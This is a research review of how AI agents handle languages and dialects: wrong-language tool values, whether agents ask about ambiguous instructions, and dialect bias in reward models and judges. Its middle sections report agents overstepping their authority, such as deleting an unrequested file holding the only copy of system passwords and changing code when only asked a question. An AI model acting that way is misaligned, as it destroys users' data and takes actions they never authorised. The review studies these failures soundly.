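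The 832 test turns come from a translated set of English tool-use conversations and include only turns in which the language of the values mattered. Some were included because an untrained model had already put values in the wrong language on them, so the error rates are much higher than a typical user would see. The main model, Qwen2.5 14B, is now old. It chose the right tool 91% of the time but put all the values in the right language only 52% of the time.

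Chauhan and colleagues tried three remedies. One was an instruction in the prompt to keep the user's language. Another was further training on correct Spanish examples. The third was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and a scoring rule rewards it for using the right language. In this comparison, both kinds of training ran for a similar length of time:

| Remedy | All values in the right language | Whole tool call correct |
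|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 59.9% | 36.1% |
| Training on correct examples | 63.8% | 40.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 74.5% | 51.5% |

The instruction described the problem exactly but helped surprisingly little. The model still often went back to English when the tool's documentation was in English, or mixed the two languages in one value.

It is unclear whether reinforcement learning or training on examples works better. Reinforcement learning scores highest in the table, but when the researchers picked the best version of each model from its whole training run, training on examples got 67.4% of calls entirely right, compared with 55.3% for reinforcement learning. Another comparison in the paper gives reinforcement learning 66.9%. Training on examples also lowered the model's score on a set of English mathematics problems from 70.8% to 62.2%, while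 reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged.

Both methods taught the model more than Spanish vocabulary. After training only on Spanish, it also kept values in the user's language more often in French and Italian. Averaged over French, Italian and Dutch, the rate rose from 46% to about 58% with either method. In Dutch alone, training on examples made the model slightly worse.

Newer models seem to make this mistake less often. *BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on 699 tasks in 23 languages, with both the requests and the tool descriptions translated. Another model then identified the main cause of 1,600 failures in English, Chinese, Thai and Tamil. Language errors were the main cause of only 3% to 5% of each model's failures. These errors were most common in Tamil, and most involved misusing a tool, such as giving it a value in the wrong language.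 The share was probably a little higher outside English, because a quarter of the 1,600 failures came from English tasks, where language errors should be rare.

The overall gap remained. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 51.3% of attempts in languages with plenty of training text, such as English, Chinese and Spanish, and on 44.8% in languages with little of it, such as Tamil, Lao and Kazakh. The corresponding rates for GPT-5.6 Terra were 45.3% and 36.8%. Wrong-language values therefore explain only a small part of recent agents' lower success rates outside English. They may also make agents do extra work without causing them to fail. On shopping tasks, agents made 1.3 to 1.8 times as many tool calls in the languages with little training text as in English. Kuang and colleagues suspect that searches in those languages matched fewer products, so the agents had to reword them and try again.

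### When the tool expects English

Keeping the user's language can also be the wrong choice. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) compared two Japanese versions of an English benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers. In one version, translated mainly by machine, the tool descriptions were in Japanese, but the code behind them still expected English values. Customers' names also appeared in the conversation in katakana, the Japanese script used for foreign names, but in the database in English letters, so an agent that searched for a name as given would find nobody.

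For the other version, Yano and colleagues replaced the names, addresses, phone numbers and prices with Japanese ones, had experts review the text and repaired tasks that nobody could have solved. They ran two agents on both versions and had a language model decide who or what had caused each failure. These are the results for 342 conversations with an online shop:

| Agent | Version | Successes | Agent's fault | Simulated customer's fault | Benchmark's fault |
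|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Machine-translated | 256 | 18 | 14 | 54 |
| GLM-5.2 | Fully localised | 279 | 23 | 36 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Machine-translated | 236 | 36 | 14 | 56 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Fully localised | 291 | 29 | 16 | 6 |

In the machine-translated version, the benchmark itself caused more than half of each agent's failures. Full localisation removed nearly all of these, but the number of failures caused by the agent changed little. Yano and colleagues think the main problem was the mismatch between the Japanese descriptions and the English code, but they made all the changes together, so the figures don't show how much each one helped. On tasks about flights and mobile phones, the two versions differed much less.

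A company could make the same mistake in a real product by translating its tool descriptions but not its code. The agent then couldn't reliably infer from the customer's language what the tool accepts. Chauhan and colleagues' Spanish shop needs *pan sin gluten*, but the machine-translated Japanese one needed the English term. A tool's description could prevent this confusion by specifying the language and format of each value, including date order and decimal mark.

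## Do models notice that an instruction has two readings, and do they ask?

A good tool description can settle which date format a system accepts, but often only the user knows which of two meanings they intended for a word. An agent that sees both meanings can look for clues, such as the user's earlier messages. If it is still unsure, it can ask, state an assumption and go ahead ("I took 04/05 to mean 4 May"), or make the assumption silently. An agent that sees only one meaning assumes it without considering these options, and gives no sign that it has made an assumption.

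### When a question is worth its cost

Asking takes the user's time, so an agent shouldn't ask about everything. A simple rule is to ask when

q × L > c

Here q is the chance that the agent's preferred reading is wrong, L is the loss if it acts on a wrong reading, and c is the loss from asking. The left side is the average loss from going ahead. The rule assumes that the user will answer and that the answer will show which reading is right.

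Suppose a manager tells an agent that looks after company equipment, "Wipe the laptops on the first floor so we can sell them." There are laptops at street level and on the floor above. The agent is 90% sure that the manager means street level, as an American would, so q is 0.1. If it wipes the wrong laptops, staff will lose work that takes 40 hours to redo. Answering a question would take the manager five minutes. Going ahead would lose an average of 0.1 × 40 hours, or four hours, so the agent should ask. Going ahead would be better only if the agent were more than 99.8% sure.

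If the manager had written, "Turn off the heating on the first floor," a mistake might lead to ten minutes of complaints and a trip back to the thermostat. At the same 90% confidence, the average loss would be one minute, so the agent should go ahead. It should also say which floor it chose, in words that don't depend on the numbering. Stating an assumption lowers L because the user may spot a mistake while it is still easy to fix, but it wouldn't help with laptops that the agent had already wiped.

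*LHAW* states the same principle in words and lists three drawbacks of asking a question. It interrupts somebody, it delays the work, and too many questions reduce the user's trust. The benchmark doesn't quantify these drawbacks, and in practice L and q are rough guesses too. For irreversible actions the imprecision often won't matter, since four hours and five minutes are so far apart that even a bad estimate leads to the same decision.

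### What developers tell their models to do

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, asks the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate" (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company expects agents to fill in the details of underspecified instructions themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

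OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to the release note copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the new version makes faithfulness to human intent one of five core values. It also clarifies how the model should understand intent and changes the guidance on controlling side effects and telling users about them.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules. Anthropic wants the model to understand its situation well enough to work out any such rule itself, and to act well in cases that the rule's writers would not have foreseen.

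The OpenAI guidance is broadly compatible with the expected-cost rule, since it allows an agent to fill in small details and calls for more care where an action has consequences. It sets no threshold, so "as appropriate" could mean at 90% confidence or at 60%. Both companies' approaches rely on the model to recognise that it is making an assumption. Their guidance covers intent and judgment in general, so a model would have to work out that a user's dialect might change what "first floor" means.

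### What happens when researchers remove a detail

Several experiments have tested whether agents ask in practice. *LHAW* (February 2026) used a language model to divide complete instructions into pieces of information and estimate how much each piece mattered and how easily an agent could guess it. The researchers then deleted one or two pieces and ran agents on the result to see whether the gap made a difference. This produced 285 incomplete tasks, some of which agents could still solve by guessing correctly.

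Agents tried each task with and without a tool for asking a simulated user. The user, played by a language model, knew the deleted details and answered only questions about those. These are some of the results, with a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded:

| Kind of task | Model | Solved with full instructions | Solved with details deleted | Solved when able to ask | Attempts with a question |
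|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using online tools | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Using online tools | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Using online tools | Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |
| Office work | GPT-5.2 | 62% | 34% | 40% | 87% |
| Office work | Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 32% | 37% | 18% |
| Repairing code | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Repairing code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
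| Repairing code | Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

The first two rows show perfect scores because the researchers kept only tasks that those models could solve with full instructions. On the tool tasks, asking recovered more than half of what GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had lost, and about 43% of what Gemini 3 Flash had lost. Asking recovered much less on office work, even though GPT-5.2 asked in most attempts.

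Asking more questions didn't reliably mean asking better ones. A language model that reviewed the attempts judged that GPT-5.2 had asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the attempts in which it asked anything. The researchers also added a note about the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions. Over 300 attempts, the model asked 124 questions when the note described a busy executive, 186 without a note and 266 when the note described a user waiting to answer. Being able to ask raised the average share of each task's checks that the model passed by 16.7 points with the executive, 23.3 without a note and 25.6 with the waiting user. Compared with having no note, the waiting user led to 80 more questions but only 2.3 points more improvement, while the executive led to 62 fewer questions and 6.6 points less improvement. A company that tells its agent not to bother people may be getting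 worse results without measuring the difference.

### What happens when a detail is ambiguous

*LHAW* mostly shows how agents respond to a missing detail, which is a different problem from a word with two meanings. *AM-Bench*, from October 2026, comes closer to the second problem because it tests ambiguous and missing information separately. Its researchers rewrote 48 tasks, with a language model drafting the changes. In one task, the full instruction is to give an exact count of the lines in a file, and the ambiguous instruction is to give a suitable summary. The version with a missing goal names the file but not what to produce.

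The researchers ran five models, each in four harnesses, which are the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work. Agents that asked a question got no reply. To estimate what an answer would have been worth, the researchers took each attempt that included a question and replaced its result with the same agent's average result on the full instructions:

| What was unclear | Attempts with a question | Success without an answer | Estimated success with answers |
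|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal, missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context, missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint, ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint, missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The average success rate with full instructions was 76.5%, so most of the drop in success would have remained even if the agent's questions had been answered. The estimates are also optimistic, since they assume that the answer to one question gives the agent all the information it needs.

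Agents asked more than twice as often about a missing goal as about an ambiguous one. Their questions addressed about 13% of the failures that full information could have prevented when the goal was ambiguous, compared with 37% when it was missing. They hardly ever asked about constraints, whether ambiguous or missing. This is worrying for softened orders like "You might want to take the pricing page out", because an agent can treat the constraint as advice, ignore it and still finish the job.

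The harness made a large difference to how often agents asked what the user meant. Agents running in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of attempts, while the averages for the other three harnesses were between 8.5% and 10.7%. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of attempts in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw. Two people using the same model in different harnesses could therefore have very different chances of being asked what they meant.

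Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found a similar split when they counted actions the user had not authorised. In one scenario, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains some junk, two project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of a live system's passwords. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but three of the four agent products in the researchers' example deleted the passwords. Across 500 scenarios, agents in OpenHands, a harness that asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. In the three more permissive products, the range was 5.4% to 27.7%.

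The wording of the request also mattered. In a set of scenarios whose prompts spelled out what the user consented to, Claude Code never overstepped. When Qu and colleagues removed only that part of the prompts, it overstepped in 17.1% of the scenarios. Users can protect themselves by stating limits, but only against misreadings they can foresee. The manager who wants the laptops wiped, for example, has no reason to explain how the floors are numbered.

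### Research agents that answer a broader question

A deep research agent searches for sources and writes a long report with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested what such agents do with vague questions. They first collected conversations in which three junior researchers had reworded a question after an unsatisfactory answer, to see what the final wording added. In 176 pairs of first and final questions, 45% of the first versions left out the scope (such as a period or a group of patients), 37% lacked the right technical term, and 33% left out a preference about the answer.

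The researchers then had a language model remove the same kinds of information from the questions in three existing benchmarks, and checked the results by hand. Three agents answered the full and the vague versions. These are their responses when all three kinds of information were gone, with ranges across the benchmarks:

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
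|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| DR Tulu | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

The reports met far fewer of the original question's requirements, and their scores fell by 26% to 65%. The share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly, so a reader who checked the references would have found nothing unusual. One full question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that helps blood to clot, for bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

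The study can't show how much quality asking would have recovered, because nobody answered the agents' questions. In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption had lost more quality than reports that showed no sign of noticing a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents noticed the gap mainly when it was serious. The scores also don't count the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can see and correct it. That benefit is smaller when the agent has already written a long report and has to rewrite it.

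### Misreadings that developers complained about

All these experiments used gaps that researchers made on purpose. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for misunderstandings in 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents, recorded from September 2024 to April 2026. A language model searched the conversations for places where the developer corrected the agent or objected to something it did, and a second pass removed cases that the conversation didn't support. This left 16,118 episodes. People who checked a sample of 200 judged 93% to be genuine.

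The agent misread what the developer wanted in 27% of the episodes. The researchers traced 44% of these misreadings, or about 12% of all episodes, to an underspecified request. A developer might ask for "pagination", meaning numbered pages, and get a page that keeps loading as the reader scrolls. The 44% figure is less certain than the 27%, because two people labelling the same episodes agreed on the cause only 65% of the time.

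In another 10% of episodes, the agent did more than the developer had asked. In one of the two recurring patterns, the agent took a question about the code, or a request to explain it, as permission to change it. This is the opposite of missing a hint, and the tests of indirect requests rarely measure it. Tang and colleagues don't report how often this pattern occurred, but they found that the agent had also misread the developer's intent in 39% of the episodes where it overstepped.

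In 38% of episodes the agent broke a rule that the developer had stated outright, which was a more common complaint than misreading. Clearer wording would have done little to prevent most of these violations.

These are percentages of complaints, so they don't show how often agents misread requests overall. The researchers couldn't count mistakes that developers fixed without complaining or never noticed. They probably caught a larger share of the mistakes that are obvious on the screen, like the wrong kind of page, than of those that look like success. If an agent deleted the wrong old branch and reported that it had deleted "the old branch", the mistake might not appear in the data. People who make their sessions public may also be unusually experienced with these tools.

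In about 90% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust to the misunderstanding, but developers themselves did much to prevent worse damage. Among the episodes where the conversation showed that someone had fixed the problem, the agent did so without being told in only 3%.

### Why an agent may not ask when dialect is the cause

These studies show that agents often fail to ask about gaps in ordinary, mostly English instructions. None of them varied the user's dialect or politeness, or compared the same request in different languages, so any conclusion about dialect is an inference, though there are reasons to expect agents to ask even less when the user writes in a dialect.

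The expected-cost rule depends on q, the agent's own estimate of the chance that it has misread the instruction. Suppose one in ten of the people who write to the equipment agent numbers floors the British way, but the model has learned mostly from American text and estimates the chance at one in a thousand. It then calculates that wiping the laptops without asking would lose an average of 0.001 × 40 hours, or about two and a half minutes. Asking takes five minutes, so it wipes them. The agent has followed the rule correctly, but the true average loss is 0.1 × 40 hours, or four hours. If the agent doesn't consider the British meaning at all, q is zero and it won't ask, however large the possible loss.

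This is worse when an instruction looks complete, because a missing goal is easier to notice than a second meaning. *LHAW* reports that, during development, replacing details with vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to confident wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the details completely sometimes helped them see that something was missing. "First floor" seems precise to a reader with only one meaning in mind. The agent that deleted two contacts when the instruction was in Indonesian had asked for clarification every time in English, where the grammar exposed the conflict.

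One way around the problem is to base some checks on the action instead of the agent's doubts. Before doing anything irreversible, an agent could describe the effects, such as "This will erase the twelve laptops in the room next to reception." The manager can then catch the mistake even if the agent never suspected one. Asking "Shall I wipe the laptops on the first floor?" would fail because both sides would agree on the words but not on what they mean. A perfect read-back in aviation can fail for the same reason. Agents would need to save such checks for actions that matter, because people who have to confirm everything soon stop reading.

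### Who has to answer the extra questions

If an agent did learn to be less confident in its reading of less familiar varieties, it would ask their speakers more questions. Suppose it asks about two in every hundred instructions from a speaker of Standard American English and ten in every hundred from a speaker of Singaporean English. If each question takes five minutes to answer, the second person spends an extra 40 minutes per hundred instructions explaining what they meant. Many of the questions would be about sentences that were already clear. Being asked "Did you mean...?" repeatedly can suggest to people that their English is at fault, and some would start writing in a more American style to avoid the questions.

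The studies above don't measure this burden, which has to be weighed against the harm done when a model guesses instead of asking. That harm falls on the same people. Someone whose instructions an agent often misreads would rather answer a question than lose a week's files, but for small, reversible jobs, the questions could easily be more of a nuisance than the mistakes.

Better-chosen questions would reduce the conflict. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to step in with a question when an agent's work ran into trouble. The reward for a question was

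reward = ln P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − ln P(goal | conversation)

P is the probability that the model assigns to a written statement of the user's true goal, and the reward is averaged over the tokens in that statement. A question scores well if the answer raises P a lot, and staying silent scores zero. On simulated customer service tasks, the untrained model stepped in 4.2 times per task on average, and the agent's success rate fell from 15.4% to 14.9%. After training, the model stepped in 1.3 times per task, and the success rate rose to 17.8%. The gain is small, and the success rates are low.

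What such a model learns to ask would depend on whose goals are in the training data. If some users number their floors the British way, asking about floors earns a large reward whenever the model had assumed the American meaning. Without such users, asking earns almost nothing, and training will tend to stop the model from doing it.

An agent can also decide whether to ask based on the instruction rather than on who wrote it. It could ask everyone who writes "04/05" on an irreversible payment which date they mean, including Americans, who may be writing to an agent that serves a London office. Some questions need asking only once. An agent could ask how a building numbers its floors and save the answer, as long as it checks again when a message comes from somebody in another office.

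## Do reward models and automated judges score dialects and languages alike?

Agents seldom ask what a user meant, so developers have to catch most misreadings by checking the agents' work. There is far too much of it for people to read, so developers hand much of the checking to other models. Reward models score replies during training. Automated judges are language models that grade another model's output, usually in tests. Both have to interpret the user's request to judge a reply, so they can misread the request too.

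### How training can reward a misreading

To build a reward model, developers collect pairs of replies to the same prompt and have people mark the better one. The reward model learns to give the better reply the higher score. Developers then train the assistant to produce high-scoring replies while keeping it fairly close to its earlier behaviour. In the standard method, the ideal result is

new(y | x) ∝ old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / b)

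Here x is the prompt, y is a reply and r(x, y) is the reply's score. Old and new are the probabilities that the assistant gives this reply before and after training, and b sets how strongly training keeps the assistant close to its old behaviour. Direct preference optimization, the method that improved a model's handling of taarof, is meant to achieve the same result without a separate reward model.

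Suppose British staff ask an agent to book the large meeting room on the first floor, meaning one storey above street level. Before training, the agent picks that room half the time and the street-level room the other half. Americans marked the training pairs, so the reward model scores the street-level booking one point higher. If b is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of that booking by exp(2), or about 7.4, and the agent now makes it 88% of the time. A judge that used the American meaning would show accuracy rising from 50% to 88%, even though accuracy by the British meaning fell from 50% to 12%.

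Scoring more bookings would not reveal the mistake, because every wrong booking counts as a success. To find it, someone would have to ask the staff which room they wanted.

In practice, assistants learn undesirable behaviour from flawed reward models, as Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) describe in *One Bias After Another*. They tested five high-quality reward models and found that well-known biases, such as those involving length and flattery, persisted. The evidence on dialect is less clear.

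### Reward models and African American English

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on AAE. They used the 1,843 prompts in RewardBench that remained after they removed the programming examples. Each prompt comes with a better and a worse reply, and a reward model is right when it scores the better reply higher. They converted the prompts and both replies into AAE with two rule-based programs, one for grammar and one for spellings that reflect pronunciation.

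All 17 reward models were right less often in African American English (AAE) than in Standard American English (SAE). The drop averaged 4 percentage points, ranged from 1 to 7, and was statistically significant for 12 of the models. For example, one model scored a refusal higher than a reply that supplied a PIN when the prompt was in SAE ("What is my partner's iPhone PIN?"), but scored the reply with the PIN higher when the prompt was in AAE ("What my partner iPhone PIN?").

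The replies had changed along with the question, so this result could have a cause other than a misread question. The reward model may have interpreted the AAE question correctly but marked down a refusal written in AAE, which was probably rare in its training data.

The study also found that when the prompt was in AAE, all 17 reward models scored SAE replies higher than AAE versions of the same replies, by an average of 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. Training on these scores would discourage an assistant from answering in AAE. Many users might not mind, since speakers of several dialects have preferred replies that use their dialect sparingly. The higher scores for SAE are also not in themselves evidence that the models misread the prompts.

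Results on human-written text were mixed. Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of AAE and SAE texts, mostly tweets, without prompts. Nine reward models scored the AAE texts higher, six scored the SAE texts higher, and two showed no reliable difference. The strong preference for SAE in the main test may therefore partly reflect awkward conversions. In an earlier check, AAE-speaking linguistics students had rated the pronunciation program 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. However, reward models are trained to score replies to prompts, so a tweet on its own is an unusual input for them.

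### From tokens to rewards

In *The Dialect Tax* (August 2026), Yang looked for the source of dialect gaps at each stage of building and using a model. Yang first checked that the paired texts meant the same thing, using a model that places texts with similar meanings close together. AAE tweets and their SAE rewrites had a similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. This rules out large differences in meaning, but the same check could not distinguish the two readings of "first floor", because the words are identical.

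The first stage is tokenisation, where AAE needed an average of 0.07 more tokens per word than SAE, while converted Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer. Yang then fed text to nine models one character at a time, which bypasses the usual splitting. The accuracy gap between SAE and AAE narrowed in four models and widened in five, so the way tokenisers split AAE during use doesn't explain the gap.

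For pretraining, Yang compared gradients, the directions in which texts would push a model's internal settings if the model trained on them. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the AAE and SAE versions of the same question scored 0.35, lower than the 0.57 for two different questions in SAE. Deleting 15% of the characters from an SAE question gave 0.36, so by this measure AAE was about as unusual to the models as badly damaged text. But the mismatch was no larger on questions that the models got wrong, so it is doubtful that the mismatch causes the wrong answers.

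The gap in answers remained in newer models. Yang cleaned up ReDial, the set of reasoning questions that AAE speakers had rewritten, and reworded its instructions. Every model family tested, including GPT-5.5, still did worse in AAE. Across nine smaller models, AAE lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, while typing noise and translation lowered it by at most 1.2.

Yang had ten reward models score the same correct answer twice, once after the question in SAE and once after the question in AAE. A reward model that responded only to meaning would give equal scores. Eight of the ten gave significantly different scores on average, but the difference didn't always favour SAE. Pooled across the reward models, answers to programming questions scored 0.43 points higher when the question was in SAE, while answers to logic and planning questions scored 0.08 and 0.14 points higher when it was in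 AAE. Mathematics showed no reliable difference. All these effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

The direction also changed with further training. One reward model built on Llama 8B scored SAE 0.41 points higher than AAE, while a version built on the instruction-tuned Llama scored AAE 0.19 points higher. Yang also tested single words, using a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and answers that were tokens found only in dialect texts or only in SAE texts. The dialect tokens scored higher, so low scores for particular dialect words can't explain the penalties on whole questions.

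Yang's study shows differences at every stage, which is a weaker claim than Yang's conclusion that the disadvantage builds up at every stage. Yang did not measure these differences in the same units and trained no models, so the results can't show how much each stage contributes to a wrong answer.

### Whether the two studies conflict

One study found that reward models consistently do worse in AAE, and the other found small gaps in both directions. Both can be right because they measured different things. Suppose a good reply scores 2.0 and a bad one 1.5 after an SAE question, and the same replies score 1.6 and 1.1 after the AAE version. Yang's test would record a 0.4-point penalty for AAE. But the good reply is still 0.5 points ahead, and an equal change to the scores of all replies to a prompt cancels out in the training formula, so the assistant would learn the same behaviour in both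 dialects.

A gap like Yang's would distort that kind of training only if its size differed between good and bad replies. Yang scored only correct answers, so the results can't show whether it does. The gap could also do harm if a developer used a fixed cut-off, for example by discarding every training conversation that scored below 1.5.

Mire and colleagues did test whether the better reply still scored higher, but they used replies in AAE, which assistants rarely write unless asked. When a prompt is in AAE, a reward model in ordinary training would mostly compare two SAE replies. Neither study reports how often the better reply scores higher in that case, the one that matters most for misread instructions.

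Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, examined how preference training had changed ten series of open models. The finished models answered nearly everyone in standard English, so a check of the replies alone would have missed a difference in what training favoured. In all ten series, after adjustments for length and for how likely each reply already was, training had favoured matching a British or Australian user's spelling over matching a user's AAE or Singaporean English. Because the comparison is mainly between spelling and grammar, it can't show whether the difference comes from the prestige of the variety or the kind of feature being matched. The study also measured how models write, not what they understand.

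### Judges that work in several languages

Researchers often use an automated judge in languages where nobody has checked it. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed 33 papers. Twenty-three had compared the judge with human judgments or known answers in at least one language, two had checked only whether it was consistent, and eight had made no direct check. Some of the checks left out languages the judge was meant for. One team built a judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English.

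The survey recommends checking a judge in every language where it will be used, having people grade at least a small sample, and recording who the graders are and which varieties they know. It also recommends keeping conventional measures where they work just as well. Its search terms didn't include "dialect", so it contains little about varieties within a language.

A judge should give the same verdict on an answer and its translation. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested this with parallel texts, and the survey reports average agreement across 25 languages of about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the test used only correct answers, and when nearly every verdict should be "correct", this statistic can be low even if the verdicts seldom differ.

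KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, avoids the need for human ratings by damaging good answers. A program shortens an answer, shuffles its sentences, changes its numbers, removes names or pads it with repetition, and the judge has to pick the original. KC tried this on a small compressed model, Qwen2.5 7B, presenting each pair in both orders:

| Language | Picked the original | Same verdict in both orders | Combined score |
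|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82% | 63% | 0.700 |
| Hindi | 84% | 67% | 0.714 |
| Arabic | 77% | 64% | 0.695 |
| Swahili | 66% | 48% | 0.550 |

The combined score is 0.6 times the first column plus 0.4 times the second, reduced if the judge favours one position. KC describes Swahili as 23 points below Hindi, but the difference is 16 points, or 23% of the Hindi score. The test used only ten original answers per language, so the small differences among English, Hindi and Arabic are not meaningful. The damage may also differ between languages, because one method removes capitalised words, and Hindi and Arabic have no capital letters.

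KC also proposes nine ways to damage the record of an agent's actions, such as swapping a tool or changing a value, but reports no results for them. They would be worth trying, since graders of agents do make language errors. One grader, for example, failed a correct Spanish email over a name. But when an instruction has two readings, a program can't determine which record is correct. A payment on 5 April is right for one user who writes 04/05 and wrong for another, so a speaker has to supply the answer.

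Automated judges don't err in one consistent direction. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, found that most judges tended to favour English answers over those in other languages, and that unfamiliar wording explained only part of this. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) used parallel texts in 23 languages and found that languages with less training text got higher scores. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers of ten African languages mostly scored answers higher than GPT-5.2 did. A developer therefore can't fix the problem by adding a few points to the scores for every language except English.

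Some newer systems perform much more evenly across languages. In *Lost in Translation: Do LVLM Judges Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), a test using images and text, GPT-5 picked the better answer 81.7% of the time in English and 80.6% in Kazakh. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged only 40.8% over 25 languages. *CroCo* (2026) reports that a newer reward model and a newer judge beat older ones on a benchmark translated into 23 languages. But translators try to preserve the meaning of each prompt, so similar scores across languages on such tests don't show that a judge would recognise when an Indonesian instruction doesn't specify how many contacts it means.

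### Two speakers side by side

Many judges compare two texts and choose one. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested whether that format makes dialect bias worse. They paired 2,019 AAE tweets with SAE versions of the same content. Three models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness, first separately and then with the two versions side by side.

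The models rated the AAE tweets less favourably even when they rated each tweet separately, and the differences mostly grew when they rated both tweets side by side. For DeepSeek-V3, the differences grew by 52% on average. Labelling each tweet's dialect generally widened the side-by-side gap further. The effect was weaker in some other Llama models the researchers tested.

They also trained Llama 3.1 8B to give each AAE tweet the ratings it had given the SAE version. This reduced the gap for about half of the traits when the model rated the two versions separately. When it rated them side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight.

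These ratings describe the tweets and, by implication, their writers. They don't measure whether a judge understands a request or can grade an answer. The SAE versions are also the more formal ones that Harvey and colleagues objected to, so dialect may not explain the whole gap. The result matters most where a model ranks people, such as job applicants, by their writing. In ordinary grading, a judge compares two replies to one user, and if both are in SAE, the judge has no dialect contrast to exaggerate.

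### When speakers disagree about a dialect

Few studies have tested judges on several English dialects with native speakers of each. *The Hrunting of AI* (Li and de Wynter, 2026) covers AAE and the English of Yorkshire, Tyneside (Geordie) and Cornwall, with West Frisian, a close relative of English, for comparison. Models answered 1,000 prompts in each variety and were told to write in that variety. Three native speakers checked every reply against six conditions, including whether it used the right dialect, had correct grammar and did what the prompt asked. A reply counted as good only if it met all six. Five models then judged the replies by the same rules.

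In this table, agreement among speakers is on a scale where 1 is perfect. The last column, calculated from the share of good replies, shows how accurate a judge would be if it ignored the replies and always gave the more common verdict:

| Variety | Agreement among speakers | Good replies | Average accuracy of judges | Always the common verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 0.98 | 92% | 84% | 92% |
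| Yorkshire | 0.96 | 97% | 80% | 97% |
| Geordie | 0.67 | 61% | 60% | 61% |
| West Frisian | 0.61 | 28% | 77% | 72% |
| Cornish English | 0.51 | 40% | 56% | 60% |

Li and de Wynter point out that among the English dialects, judges did worse where speakers agreed less. They suggest that dialects with few speakers have less settled norms and less text for a model to learn from. Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. The last column shows that nearly all the AAE and Yorkshire replies were good, so people could easily agree and a judge could be right by approving everything. In all four English dialects, the average judge did worse than it would have by giving the same verdict every time. It did better only in West Frisian, although speakers agreed less there than about Geordie.

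The researchers then tried to improve a small judge, Qwen3 8B. Training it on the speakers' own verdicts worked best, raising accuracy from 55% to 70% in Cornish English, from 84% to 96% in Yorkshire and from 87% to 92% in AAE, but it did not raise accuracy in Geordie. The trained judge's Yorkshire and AAE scores are almost exactly what it would get by approving every reply, so they may not show much skill. The Cornish gain is more convincing, because giving every reply the same verdict would not reach 70% there.

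Training on synthetic examples, which a model had rewritten and labelled, lowered accuracy in Cornish English by 9 points but helped in Yorkshire and West Frisian. (The paper's discussion lists Yorkshire among the varieties that synthetic data harmed, which contradicts its results.) Direct preference optimization lowered accuracy by 17 points, but the researchers tried it only on Cornish English, so this doesn't show that preference training fails wherever speakers disagree.

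The failure on Cornish English is understandable because models had trouble even identifying the dialect, and some wrote in Cornish, a separate Celtic language, instead. A judge trained on extra examples from such a model learns the model's mistakes.

### What more dialect data would need to contain

Preference datasets contain little dialect data. Kou and colleagues searched two public ones with software that recognises dialect features, and it flagged fewer than 1% of the prompts. They tried adding more by retraining a small model with extra pairs in which the better reply was in AAE or Singaporean English. Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 pairs made no detectable difference to dialect features outside the training pairs, but adding 60,000, a third of all the data, made the model match its users more.

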